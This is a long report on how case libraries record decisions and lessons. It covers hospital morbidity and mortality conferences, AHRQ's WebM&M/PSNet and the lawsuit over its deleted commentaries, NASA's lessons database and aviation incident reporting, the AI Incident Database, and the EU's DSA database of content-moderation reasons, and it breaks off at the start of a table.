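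In *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences associated with the implementation of patient safety initiatives*, François, Prate and colleagues (2016) examined 59 conferences in three French university hospitals. They read a year's paperwork, sat in on a meeting of each conference, and spent a year tracking every action the conferences agreed on. They identified 282 actions from 42 of the conferences and none from the other 17.

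| What departments did about the 282 actions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named a person responsible | 150 | 53% |
| Set a timeline | 97 | 34% |
| Carried out the action in full | 187 | 66% |
| Carried it out in part | 28 | 10% |
| Formally measured its effect | 35 | 12% |
| Assessed its effect informally | 38 | 13% |

So conferences did lead to action, but usually no one found out whether it helped. Only eight of the 59 checked on earlier actions at each meeting.

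François and colleagues also scored each conference by adding up points for its actions. Among those with high scores, 94% kept a record of the actions they had decided on, compared with 57% of the rest. This is weaker support for record-keeping than it looks, because the researchers found many of the actions by reading those records, so a department that acted without writing anything down would have scored badly. High scorers were also much more likely to present cases in a standard format (81% against 29%). That difference is harder to attribute to how the researchers found the actions, though well-organised departments may be more likely both to use a standard format and to act.

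Following up does seem achievable. *Cyclic workflow to improve implementation of learning points from morbidity and mortality meetings* describes a team that gave every action a named owner and usually checked the list at the next meeting. Over ten meetings, the team completed 37 of 39 actions. The other two were assigned to staff in other departments.

Evidence that these conferences improve patients' outcomes is mixed. François and colleagues mention a few single-hospital studies that found fewer cardiac arrests or cases of pneumonia, and others that found no improvement. A randomised trial would be more reliable, and *Implementation of an in situ simulation-based training adapted from Morbidity and Mortality conference cases* is the protocol for one. The trial assigns 15 wards to an ordinary conference, to written feedback about the cases, or to practising them in simulations, and compares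 how often patients come to harm.

### Blame, hindsight and lessons that come back

Case conferences tend to focus on technical problems and on individuals. In *Learning from Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, De Vos, Hamming and Marang-Van De Mheen (2021) reviewed eight years of records from surgical conferences. The conferences had evaluated 10,883 complications and drawn 318 lessons, about one for every 34 complications. Of these lessons, 87% were technical and 74% concerned individuals. Clinicians told the researchers that they found technical problems more interesting and easier to control.

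In the same records, 43 lessons (14%) came up more than once. Half of these concerned managing medicines, and nearly half concerned care after the operation, which depends on many people. The clinicians blamed staff turnover, among other things. In a teaching hospital, the people who heard a lesson may have left by the time the problem recurs.

Hindsight bias is harder to detect, because everyone at the conference knows how the case ended. In one study of a structured format for presentations, most participants judged 54% of complications avoidable, up from 23% before the change. Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, interpret this increase as better recognition of avoidable harm. They may be right, but a fuller retelling also gives people more steps to criticise once they know the outcome. Nobody had an independent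 measure of which complications were avoidable.

Surgeons at Leiden University Medical Center, where de Vos works, stopped choosing cases for their bad outcomes because safety researchers had called for studying care that goes well as well as care that goes wrong. Every week they now discuss all the patients discharged in the previous week and all those scheduled for the next. This format may also help with hindsight, because the team discusses each planned case once before anyone knows the result. De Vos and her co-authors think it gives a truer picture of how often things go wrong, although they offer impressions of the format, not measurements.

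### Bringing an AI-supported decision to the conference

Hospitals still appear to be training people for such cases. A University of Chicago (2026) teaching session in June covered how doctors should document a decision to follow or override an AI alert. *Successful Patient Incident Investigations of Intelligent and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (HIMSS, 2026), offered at a health technology conference in March, covered investigating deaths and injuries that involve AI. Neither was a case conference, and published accounts of one that reviewed an AI-supported decision are hard to find.

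An invented case shows what the presenter would need. A woman comes to an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache. An AI tool reads her notes and rates migraine as by far the most likely cause. The doctor sends her home with painkillers, and the next day she returns with bleeding around the brain.

The log contains the tool's output and the time of her discharge, but not what the doctor thought before reading the output, and the lesson the conference can draw depends heavily on that.

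| Doctor's first view | AI's output | Doctor's final view | What the conference should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible bleed | Migraine | Migraine | Why did the doctor give up a correct suspicion? |
| Migraine | Migraine | Migraine | What did both miss, and did the agreement end the search too early? |
| Migraine | Possible bleed | Migraine | Why did the doctor reject a correct warning? |
| Possible bleed | Migraine | Possible bleed | What made the doctor hold firm? |

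The cases in the first two rows leave identical logs. In the first, the tool's output led a doctor to abandon the right answer, and the hospital might need to change how or when the output appears. In the second, the doctor would probably have made the same mistake without the tool. A doctor asked weeks later which case occurred would already know about the bleed, so the doctor has to record a first view before the output appears. One line would be enough, and a hospital could ask for it only when the stakes are high.

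The presenter also needs the original output and the exact version of the tool. If the supplier has updated the tool since, re-entering the woman's notes may produce a different answer. A version number may not be enough, because settings and configuration also affect how these systems behave, according to the HIMSS session description. If the doctor typed a question to a language model, the wording matters too. Doctors at the Chicago session were taught to phrase prompts neutrally, because a leading question can make a model more likely to give the answer the question implies.

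In the last row of the table, the woman gets her scan and nothing goes wrong, so a conference that selects cases by harm would never discuss hers. Selecting cases this way can also make a good tool look unreliable. Suppose the tool rated 2,000 patients as having migraine in a year and four of them had a bleed. It was right 99.8% of the time, but staff who reviewed only those four cases would see it fail every time. To judge the tool, they also need the other 1,996 cases and an estimate of how many bleeds doctors miss without it. A weekly review of every patient, as in Leiden, would supply some of this information.

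Finally, the conference would need someone present with the authority to act on its conclusion by changing the AI tool's settings, switching it off or pressing the supplier. The two unfinished actions in the *Cyclic workflow* meetings depended on other departments, and fixing a fault in an AI tool will often depend on another company.

### How WebM&M made the conference public

Lessons from a case conference usually stay inside the hospital. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, wanted a version that anyone could read. It had the idea soon after *To Err Is Human*, an influential report on medical error, was published. It contracted a team at the University of California, San Francisco, to create WebM&M (Morbidity and Mortality Rounds on the Web).

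Under the rules on PSNet's *Help* page, a health worker submits a case without naming the patient, the staff or the hospital. Editors choose cases for their clinical interest, their teaching value and what they reveal about how care is organised. They usually invite an expert to write a commentary. The submitter gets no author credit but receives $300, paid anonymously. Each month the editors turn one case into a "Spotlight", with slides and a quiz, and readers who complete it can earn the continuing-education credit that many of them need.

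The site's editor, Robert Wachter, reported in *Introducing the Redesigned AHRQ Patient Safety Network* (2015) that the site had published 360 cases and awarded nearly 70,000 hours of credit by late 2015. These figures show that people used the site, but they don't show whether patients were safer as a result. That year AHRQ merged it into its sister site, the Patient Safety Network (PSNet), a catalogue of nearly 11,000 articles, books and other resources.

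Anonymity makes it easier to admit a mistake, but it also prevents readers from comparing the story with the patient's chart, so they have to trust that it is accurate. Because the cases are selected, nobody can use the collection to estimate how common an error is. Inside hospitals, anonymity may help less than one would hope. Steel and colleagues describe a study in which anonymous conferences were no more likely than others to look beyond individual performance, though participants liked the idea of anonymity.

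A pair of cases published in March 2025 as "Not All Headaches are Due to Migraine" is an example of what readers received. According to WBUR's *How losing the Patient Safety Network could impact public health*, doctors first diagnosed both patients with migraine, but each had a more serious condition. In WBUR's account, these were ordinary diagnostic errors with no AI involved.

A log of either patient's first visit would show a headache and a diagnosis of migraine, just as it would for someone who had a migraine. Around 12% of Americans get migraines, so the diagnosis is a natural first guess. A doctor who makes it may seldom learn when it was wrong, particularly if the patient goes elsewhere next time. The published cases give both the first and final diagnoses, so a reader can look for the point at which a doctor might have suspected something else. They also bring together two errors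 that one doctor might not see in years of practice.

### The deleted commentaries and the cancelled contract

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "gender ideology", and the government's personnel office told agencies to take down public material that promoted it. AHRQ removed PSNet articles containing terms such as "transgender" and "LGBTQ". One was a commentary on endometriosis, co-written by Celeste Royce, that included a sentence on diagnosing the condition in transgender and gender-nonconforming people. Another, co-written by Gordon Schiff, was about missed chances to assess a patient's suicide risk and included a sentence on the higher risk in LGBTQ communities.

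Royce and Schiff, both of Harvard Medical School, sued on 12 March. According to a brief by their lawyers at the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organisation, AHRQ had offered to repost censored versions of the articles. The doctors argued that the government had opened the site to private authors and could not then exclude them for their viewpoint. They also argued that it had removed the articles without the reasoned basis that American administrative law requires.

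While the case was under way, the government cut the site's funding. The University of California, Davis, which by then ran PSNet, lost its contract on 25 March, the day the migraine cases appeared. The explanation was "shifting priorities". Officials may have had fuller reasons on file, but outsiders could not tell from those two words whether anyone had weighed the library's value, or what would have to change for the decision to be wrong.

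The doctors did better in court, where Judge Leo Sorokin found on 23 May that they were likely to prove "a textbook example of viewpoint discrimination", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Schiff v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025) gave the government seven days to restore "complete, unaltered versions" of both commentaries and everything else by private authors that it had removed under the order. The articles were back on 27 May. The government then tried to have the case dismissed, but the judge refused in September because reposting under a court order did not show that the removals would not happen again.

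In February 2026 the two sides reached a binding agreement. The ACLU of Massachusetts says the agreement requires the government to keep the restored articles up and bars it from removing others under the same executive order or the personnel office's memo. The lawsuit was about the deletions, so winning it did not bring back the contract.

The site's archive survived, since the articles were reposted there. Clive Flashman therefore overstated the loss in *The legacy and loss of AHRQ’s Patient Safety Net* by mourning the site's "sudden closure". Patrick Romano, a former co-editor, expected the site to stay online without updates, according to This Week Health's *Trump Administration Cuts Funding for Vital Patient Safety Network*. An AHRQ page still describes weekly updates and names UC Davis as one of the site's managers. That is hard to reconcile with the cancelled contract, and the page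 may be out of date. If nobody is adding cases, the library has nothing on medical AI tools released since March 2025, and nobody is correcting older commentaries as medicine changes.

### Who should hold a case library

Public funding had made PSNet free to readers and independent of any one hospital, but it also let a single government delete articles and stop new ones within about two months. Moving such a library to a private owner would not obviously make it safer. Royce and Schiff won because the First Amendment restricts what the government may do to speech. A hospital chain or software company that deleted an embarrassing case from its own site would not face a First Amendment claim, and it would have a stronger motive than most governments to delete cases about its own mistakes.

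A better arrangement would separate funding from editorial control. A government, or AI companies jointly, could pay for a library through a long-term grant to a university or professional society whose editors alone decide what to publish. The grant could still end, so other institutions should hold full copies. WebM&M was partly protected in this way because organisations including Medscape and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement had republished some of its cases.

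The library should also keep every version of a case and show what changed. If AHRQ had quietly reposted the suicide commentary without its sentence about LGBTQ patients, a doctor reading it for the first time could not have known that a risk factor was missing.

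## Two NASA case libraries, one neglected and one used

A case library can have secure funding and still be little used. NASA has paid since the 1990s for a database of lessons from its projects. When auditors asked NASA managers about the database in 2001, and again a decade later, most were getting little from it. NASA also runs a library of aviation incident reports, which now receives more than 10,000 reports in most months.

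Both libraries began long before modern AI and deal mainly with hardware, procedures and human error. But an organisation that collects its AI-supported decisions will face the same problems of getting people to contribute cases and to read them.

### The database that managers were supposed to use

NASA put its Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) online in the mid-1990s. A typical entry describes an event, the lesson someone drew from it and a recommendation. Bell's *Ideas for Applying Artificial Intelligence to NASA Lessons Learned* reproduces one about recovering the Orion capsule from the sea after a test flight in December 2014. Securing the capsule aboard the ship took more than seven hours from splashdown. The team concluded that the operation was too complicated, and that people trained for it had been called away and replaced by others who weren't.

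NASA's rules told project managers to consult LLIS before major milestones and to submit any significant lessons of their own. After NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, whether NASA was applying past lessons. GAO sent a questionnaire to all 192 programme and project managers, and 60% replied. GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) reported that 23% of respondents had submitted a lesson in the previous two years. Another 30% didn't know whether they had, so the true share may be higher. Only 17.5% had applied a lesson they found in LLIS, and 27% had not known the system existed before the survey.

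NASA recorded the problem in LLIS itself, in an October 2002 entry titled *Lessons Learned Not Being Inputted Into Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) Database*. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia also heard that engineers used the database only ad hoc. NASA later quoted the passage reporting this in its slides.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen managers (57%) had used LLIS and 12 (43%) had contributed to it. These figures are not directly comparable with GAO's lower ones, because GAO asked about a two-year period and the review asked about a whole project. Only six of the 16 users called the system useful. One of the others reported finding nothing of use, "but we were able to say that we had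 checked this box".

From 2006 to 2009 NASA added only about 20 lessons a year to the system, and more than half came from one centre, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. The yearly total jumped to 94 in 2010, mainly because the Kennedy Space Center filed 78 lessons about the Space Shuttle. In 2009 NASA spent $511,000 on the system and added 23 lessons. That is roughly $22,000 per lesson, although some of the money paid for related work. By 2011 the yearly cost was $782,000.

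### What the managers said, and NASA's reply

Managers who didn't read LLIS told the auditors that it was outdated, hard to use and full of lessons from projects unlike their own. GAO's *NASA* (2002) quotes an official who needed about two weeks to go through the database, which then held just over 900 lessons. NASA never rechecked whether entries were still relevant.

Managers who didn't contribute mostly blamed a lack of time and money. One described writing up lessons as "essentially unfunded scope" on projects already short of both, and added that NASA breaks up a team soon after launch. Some of those GAO surveyed also feared looking incompetent, and one said that "people are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up".

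Only 10 of the 28 managers in the later audit knew that NASA's rules required them to contribute lessons. NASA had also relaxed those rules, which until 2007 had asked for lessons throughout a project, so that lessons were required only when the project closed. The auditors pointed out that a project may have changed managers several times by then, so nobody may be left who remembers the early decisions. Anyone who does remember them will be prone to hindsight bias.

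NASA's Chief Engineer accepted all four of the auditors' recommendations and promised to appoint a Chief Knowledge Officer, who would write a strategy by March 2013. But he cited monthly usage figures to argue that LLIS was worth its cost, and the auditors remained sceptical. Usage figures are weak evidence because LLIS is open to the public and a visit doesn't show that anyone learned anything. GAO had noticed in 2002 that NASA counted searches but not how often project teams applied what they found.

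The system still exists. NASA's *Lessons Learned* web page, which includes a photograph from May 2024, describes it as the agency's main way of collecting and sharing lessons, alongside courses, briefings and articles. NASA did appoint a Chief Knowledge Officer, who now helps to maintain the system, according to NASA's *Knowledge Management*. NASA's *LLIS Data Instructions* gives the size of the collection as about 2,100 documents. No later survey seems to have been published that would show whether managers use the system more than they did in 2012.

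### The path of an aviation report

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

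The FAA decided to pay for one. It recognised that pilots would not confess mistakes to the agency that punishes them, so it asked NASA, which has no enforcement role, to run the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker fills in a form online or on paper. The top strip holds the person's name and address.
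2. Two analysts read the report within five working days.
3. If it describes a hazard that needs attention, the analysts send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can do something about it.
4. The analysts group reports of the same event and choose some for fuller study. They may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
5. They return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, remove anything else that could identify people, and destroy the original.
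6. The finished record goes into a public database. Excerpts from some reports appear in *Callback*, a monthly bulletin.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (2021) requires each of its analysts to have at least ten years' experience in fields such as flying, air traffic control or maintenance.

In return for the report, the FAA will not fine a pilot who broke a rule or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold, though it will still record the violation. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent NASA the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. The returned strip is the pilot's evidence for the last condition.

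NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first. By its fiftieth anniversary, it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, a quieter month than most, it received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports.

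NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so an alert succeeds only if the recipient acts. In 2023 the system alerted the FAA to a problem with a holding pattern (the loop aircraft fly while they wait) near the Gipper navigation beacon. The FAA found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the loop, so each group could have relied on its own chart without knowing that the other's was different. The FAA replied that it was telling the Chicago control centre and that corrected charts should be ready by 5 October.

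That change is small, but the documents show what the FAA found and promised to do. NASA says the reports also had considerable influence on bigger reforms, including a 1981 rule against distracting activity in the cockpit at critical stages of flight. Their contribution to that rule is harder to determine because it had other causes.

### What incident reports leave out

Like the selected cases in WebM&M, voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. Suppose pilots make 200 errors a year at one airport and report one in ten, while pilots at another make 100 and report four in ten. The library will receive 20 reports about the first airport and 40 about the second, so the safer airport will look twice as dangerous.

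The same uncertainty affects trends. *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from the safety foundation ACSF, reports that submissions to the foundation's own programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. It suggests that winter weather may have raised the earlier figures, safety may have improved, or fewer people may have bothered to report, but the count alone cannot show which.

NASA also does not verify what reporters tell it, as it warns users of the Aviation Safety Reporting System's *ASRS Database Online*. Confidentiality limits how far a later review can go, because analysts cannot ask the reporter more questions once they have returned the identification strip and destroyed the original report.

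*ASRS*, by the staff of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, argues that reports can often explain why something went wrong. They can often explain why a person made a mistake, such as being tired or misreading a chart. They seldom explain why equipment or a procedure was designed as it was, because the people who file reports usually weren't there when it was designed. A 737 MAX pilot could have reported that the nose kept dropping, but not that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds.

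The Orion entry that Bell reproduces from LLIS gives no reason why the planners chose such a complicated recovery, although LLIS might be expected to do better, since project managers make design decisions. A reader learns that the plan worked badly, but not what the planners were trying to achieve or whether a simpler plan would also have achieved it.

### Why one library is used and the other is not

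The two libraries differ in several ways, and nobody has run an experiment to test the effect of each difference separately. They also serve very different groups. NASA had 192 programme and project managers in 2001, whereas ASRS accepts reports from all of American aviation, so the gap in the number of reports proves little. Managers' comments about LLIS are better evidence, and they support some explanations more than others.

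*Relevance to daily work* has the most support. In GAO's survey, 53% of managers found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. They knew much more about lessons from their own programmes and centres than about those from elsewhere, and learned mainly from reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues. A decade later, managers still complained that LLIS had little to do with their projects. JPL, the one steady contributor, had an internal lessons process that covered all its projects, which also suggests that people take more trouble over lessons close to their own work. Pilots are more likely to find each other's reports relevant because thousands of them use the same airports and types of aircraft, so another crew could easily make the same mistake soon afterwards.

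The evidence for *protecting the reporter* is good but incomplete. Managers told GAO that they feared for their reputations, and the FAA gave up control of ASRS because it expected pilots to have similar fears. But fear cannot explain why managers failed to read LLIS, since searching a database would not put their careers at risk. The reasons for not contributing that the auditors published in 2012 were also mostly about time and usefulness, though managers may have been reluctant to tell an auditor that they were afraid.

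The benefit of *paid expert readers* is closer to conjecture. An ASRS reporter only has to describe what happened, and specialists then turn the account into a usable record. LLIS asked busy managers to identify a lesson, which could then go through a committee, a legal check and a review at headquarters. Paying someone to interview the managers would answer their complaint about time, but the auditors didn't test this. They did find that money alone achieved little. Between 2008 and 2010, NASA headquarters gave its Glenn Research Center about $470,000 for LLIS work, and Glenn produced five lessons. JPL received $70,000 and produced 35. These figures overstate the difference, because Glenn's money also supported work for the whole agency and JPL added funds of its own.

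The case for pushing lessons out to users is also mostly conjecture. Managers asked GAO for alerts and a lesson of the month, so they thought these would help. NASA did set up LLIS to notify people automatically about new lessons that matched their registered interests, according to an undated NASA page. There is no evidence that this increased use, and such notices reach only people who already care enough to sign up.

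*Callback* reaches a large audience, with more than 1.5 million reads in a typical year. In 2023 it had about 33,200 email subscribers and 741,800 views. If every subscriber had opened all 12 issues once, that would account for only a little over half of the views. Many people must have looked for the bulletin or returned to it, which they would be unlikely to do if it were dull or irrelevant.

NASA barely enforced its requirement, and most of the managers surveyed in 2012 didn't know about it. The audits therefore show that a written rule is not enough to make a library succeed, but they don't establish that compulsory libraries fail and voluntary ones succeed.

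### Searching the libraries with language models

Language models could deal with one of the managers' complaints, that useful lessons are buried among irrelevant ones. A keyword search for "fastener" may miss a lesson about a "latch". A language-model search typically converts the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, finds the documents closest in meaning to the question, and has a model write an answer from them.

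Bell, the Chief Knowledge Officer at the Kennedy Space Center, presents several tools for LLIS, including AI search from within a spreadsheet and a chatbot that asks what users need and recommends material. In 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, described a more ambitious project. Its software is meant to send people relevant knowledge while they work, even if they don't know what to ask. This would combine the two features LLIS most obviously lacked, relevance and sending lessons to users.

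Neither Bell nor DARPA gives an accuracy figure for these tools, and published measurements of how well language models search either NASA library are hard to find. Even so, interest in automated analysis is growing. In May 2026, ASRS was changing the structure of its database, so it asked people who process the data with scripts how they use it.

A proper test would measure both *precision*, the share of results that are relevant, and *recall*, the share of relevant lessons that the search finds. Suppose 20 lessons in LLIS bear on a new project, and a search tool returns 25 lessons, of which 15 are relevant. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. A manager can judge precision by reading the results but can't tell from them that five relevant lessons are missing. The first trigger for the invented sepsis alert had the same problem.

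Measuring recall requires someone to read the whole collection and list everything relevant. NASA staff have done this at least twice. GAO describes one project whose staff reviewed every lesson in LLIS and attached the applicable ones to its plans, and another whose teams sorted through the full set by technical discipline. If NASA still has those lists, it could run an AI tool on the same projects, using only the lessons available at the time, and count the listed lessons the tool missed. The reviewers will have overlooked some lessons too, so an expert should check any extra ones the tool finds before marking them as errors.

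Even when a search finds the right entry, a model can leave out the reason for a decision when it retells it. Bell had ChatGPT turn an LLIS entry into a story. The entry, unusually, records both a design choice and the reason for it. Engineers on an instrument for the International Space Station tracked their software requirements in the same system as all their other requirements, because handling them separately "creates unnecessary work". In the story, the engineers make the same choice "with their wisdom", and no other reason is given. The moral is to embrace established wisdom, which would be poor advice for a team whose established system could not handle software.

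One playful example doesn't show how often this happens, and current models are much better at preserving reasons when asked. The example does suggest checking whether an AI summary of a case library has kept the stated reason and its conditions.

### The AI Incident Database

AI also has a public case library, the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Modeled on aviation's incident databases, it collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a published report of an incident. Editors group reports about the same event and record details such as the date, the system's alleged developer and deployer, and who was allegedly harmed.

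ASRS begins with a confidential account by someone who was involved, while the AI Incident Database relies mainly on news coverage and other public material. A database entry can therefore include the reasons for deploying a system only if the company, a court or a journalist has already made them public. An entry built from the press reports of Waymo's freeway incidents, for example, would not show why the company had thought its cars were ready to return. The database is still useful for learning what kinds of failure have occurred, and a team preparing a decision record could search it for assumptions that have failed elsewhere.

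AI companies could collect fuller accounts internally, as many airlines do with their own staff. NASA's paper on ASRS identifies the weaknesses of these internal systems. Fear of liability can distort an investigation, and a company may suppress information that makes it look bad. Nobody else learns from the reports unless the company shares them, which is why United's warning did not reach TWA.

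An independent reporting system for AI could copy NASA's expert readers and its removal of names, but it would also need legal protection for engineers against retaliation by their employers. The FAA can reassure pilots by promising not to penalise them because it is the body that might suspend their licences. An engineer at an AI company usually has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear being fired or sued for revealing confidential information, so a similar promise from a regulator would offer little comfort. With legal protection in place, analysts could telephone the engineer before removing the name from the report and ask what the team had assumed when it decided to deploy the AI system.

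## The European Union's public database of reasons for content moderation

The AI Incident Database depends on reasons that have already become public, whereas European Union law requires online platforms to publish their reasons for moderating content. When a platform removes a post, hides a product listing or suspends an account, it must tell the user why and send a copy of the explanation to a public database.

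Platforms make many of these decisions automatically. The database does not distinguish machine learning from simpler automation, such as matching an upload against a list of known terrorist videos, so its figures for automated decisions cover both.

### What a platform must tell the user

The duty comes from Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022. The statement of reasons must tell the user:

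- what the restriction is and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances the platform relied on;
- whether it used automation;
- which law or which of the platform's own rules the content broke, and why the content falls under it;
- how to challenge the decision.

All hosting services, including cloud storage companies, must give users this statement. Online platforms are services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores. Article 24(5) requires them to also send each statement to the DSA Transparency Database, run by the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the public copy leaves out personal data, the content itself and the options for appeal, which concern only the user.

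The Act requires platforms to give reasons that are "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the Act sets no benchmark for this, so each platform decides how much detail is enough.

### How big the database is

The database opened in September 2023. On 16 November 2026 its search page listed 4,703,188,975 statements, according to Brandes. The European Commission's *Search “Statements of reasons”* page covers only the last six months, so this count excludes older statements and averages about 26 million a day, or 300 a second. A few shopping services account for much of the volume. Kieran Maynard's *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, an unofficial analysis, puts product removals by Google Shopping alone at hundreds of millions a month.

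In September 2026 the European Commission counted 367 active platforms and reported that 43% of decisions over the previous six months were fully automated. The platforms label the decisions themselves, and some of the labels are hard to believe.

A later reviewer may have trouble finding an old statement. Statements disappear from the search page after six months. The FAQ says the downloadable daily files stay up for 18 months before going into an archive, whereas the European Commission's *Explore Data Overview* says they cover five years.

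### One statement, field by field

TikTok sent the statement below on the evening of 18 May 2026. It appears in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026).

| Field | TikTok's entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content |
| Facts and circumstances | The decision followed "own-initiative investigations" |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions |
| Contractual ground | Misinformation |
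| Why the content breaks the rule | A summary of TikTok's misinformation policy, then a note that automation detected the violation and helped make the decision |
| Is it illegal? | N/A |
| Territory | 29 countries: the whole EU, Liechtenstein and Norway |
| Content type and posting date | Video, 18 May 2026 |
| Category | Negative effects on civic discourse or elections |
| Source | Own voluntary initiative |
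| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully automated |
| Date applied | 18 May 2026 |

The statement tells a reader who decided, what happened to the video, where and when, but not what the video said. TikTok's policy covers hoaxes, misleading AI-generated content, conspiracy theories and other false information, and a reader cannot tell from the statement which of these the software flagged the video for.

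The European Commission's database also contains a statement that TikTok filed ten minutes earlier about a different video. Its explanation is identical except that it lacks the last sentence, which is about automated decision-making. TikTok marked this decision "Not Automated", so presumably a person watched the video and judged it, but the statement doesn't include that person's reasons either.

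A third statement, filed a minute after the first, concerns a text that TikTok removed for harassment. TikTok wrote in the free text that it had acted on a report that the content broke its rules, but recorded in the source field that it had acted on its own initiative. The form's option for "other type of notification" would have fitted. Anyone counting user reports from the European Commission's data would miss this one.

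### Terms and conditions as the default reason

Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) analysed 131 million statements made by 15 platforms in November 2023 and estimated that more than 99.8% relied on the platform's own terms rather than on any law. Terms are easier to cite because, unlike national laws, they are the same everywhere. Some platforms also report content under their terms when it breaks both the terms and the law, as LinkedIn and Pinterest openly say they do.

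The figure is easy to misread because a statement's ground and its category are separate fields. Ranucci and colleagues sometimes treat it as the share of statements in a catch-all category. The ground for TikTok's video was "terms and conditions", but its category was fairly specific. Still, platforms choose the catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", more often than any other, according to the Commission's summary.

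The form may be partly to blame. Almost anything a platform removes under a specific rule also violates its terms, so the catch-all category is nearly always a true answer. The official keywords for the catch-all even include nudity and age-specific restrictions, which overlap with other categories. Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort passages from the written policies of 31 services into the database's categories. The model was not at risk of fines, but it still chose the catch-all more often than any other category, for 21.4% of its assignments. This is weak evidence because a human annotator agreed with only about 30% of the specific categories the model assigned in a test sample. The overlap in the official keywords is better evidence because anyone can check it.

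The categories are also written as if every rule were about a harm, so a marketplace that removes a seller for not verifying an address can only choose a catch-all category.

### Platforms that contradict their own reports

*Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) studied 439 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first four months. TikTok filed 235 million and X about 608,000, although the two companies claimed similar numbers of users. About 99% of decisions applied across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. None of the eight platforms reported the language of the content, so nobody could use the data to check whether automated moderation works worse in, say, Maltese than in English.

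X said it had moderated everything by hand, on the same day it detected the content. But its periodic transparency reports, which the DSA also requires, described automated tools.

The Commission tried to fix such conflicts by requiring a common template for transparency reports from July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, tested the result for the second half of that year by comparing 630 million statements from the same eight platforms with the first reports to use the template. The table shows the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. These numbers should be about equal in both sources.

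| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
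| X | none | 20.87 million |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the number of statements filed is close to the number of moderation actions reported. YouTube reported roughly 175 times as many actions as it filed statements for. Snapchat's error is in the opposite direction. It filed 1.76 million statements about content that users had reported as illegal, but its report lists 2,961 such actions.

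The labels for automation are also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. TikTok marked 91% of its statements that way. X marked almost none, yet it claimed to have dealt with nearly all the content the day it was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. X also classed almost all of its roughly 218,000 items as "synthetic media", meaning AI-generated or manipulated content. The 43% figure for the whole database combines labels that companies use in different ways, so it is a poor estimate of how much moderation is automated.

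The Act requires platforms to file statements "without undue delay", but how quickly they filed also varied. YouTube typically filed the day after the decision, while the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X.

X had the lowest score of the eight for its database entries, 1 out of 5, and tied for the highest for its report, 4.67. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two. If so, the conflicts look more like poor coordination than concealment, but separate teams would not explain why X let the conflicts continue for two years after researchers pointed them out.

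This kind of comparison can test a record's fidelity, which reading the record alone cannot do. The test is limited because the same company writes both documents. A disagreement means that at least one is wrong or that the company is counting different things, but both may be wrong even when they agree.

### Brandes's test of the form and of 25 real statements

Brandes used the database to try out the ten questions that a decision record should answer. Brandes assigned each of the form's 35 fields to a question, and graded each question "full" if a dedicated field could hold the answer, "partial" if a field could hold only part of it or a reader would have to infer it, and "none" if no field could hold it.

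To see what platforms write, Brandes then put the 396 platforms in the database's filter into a random order and took the first statement listed for 2 November 2026 from each until there were 25. Two of the 25 came from later dates because of errors in the database. A language model graded the statements under rules Brandes had written beforehand. A second model reviewed the grades, and Brandes checked the revised version.

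| Question | Room on the form | Full answers in 25 statements | Full answers, stricter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
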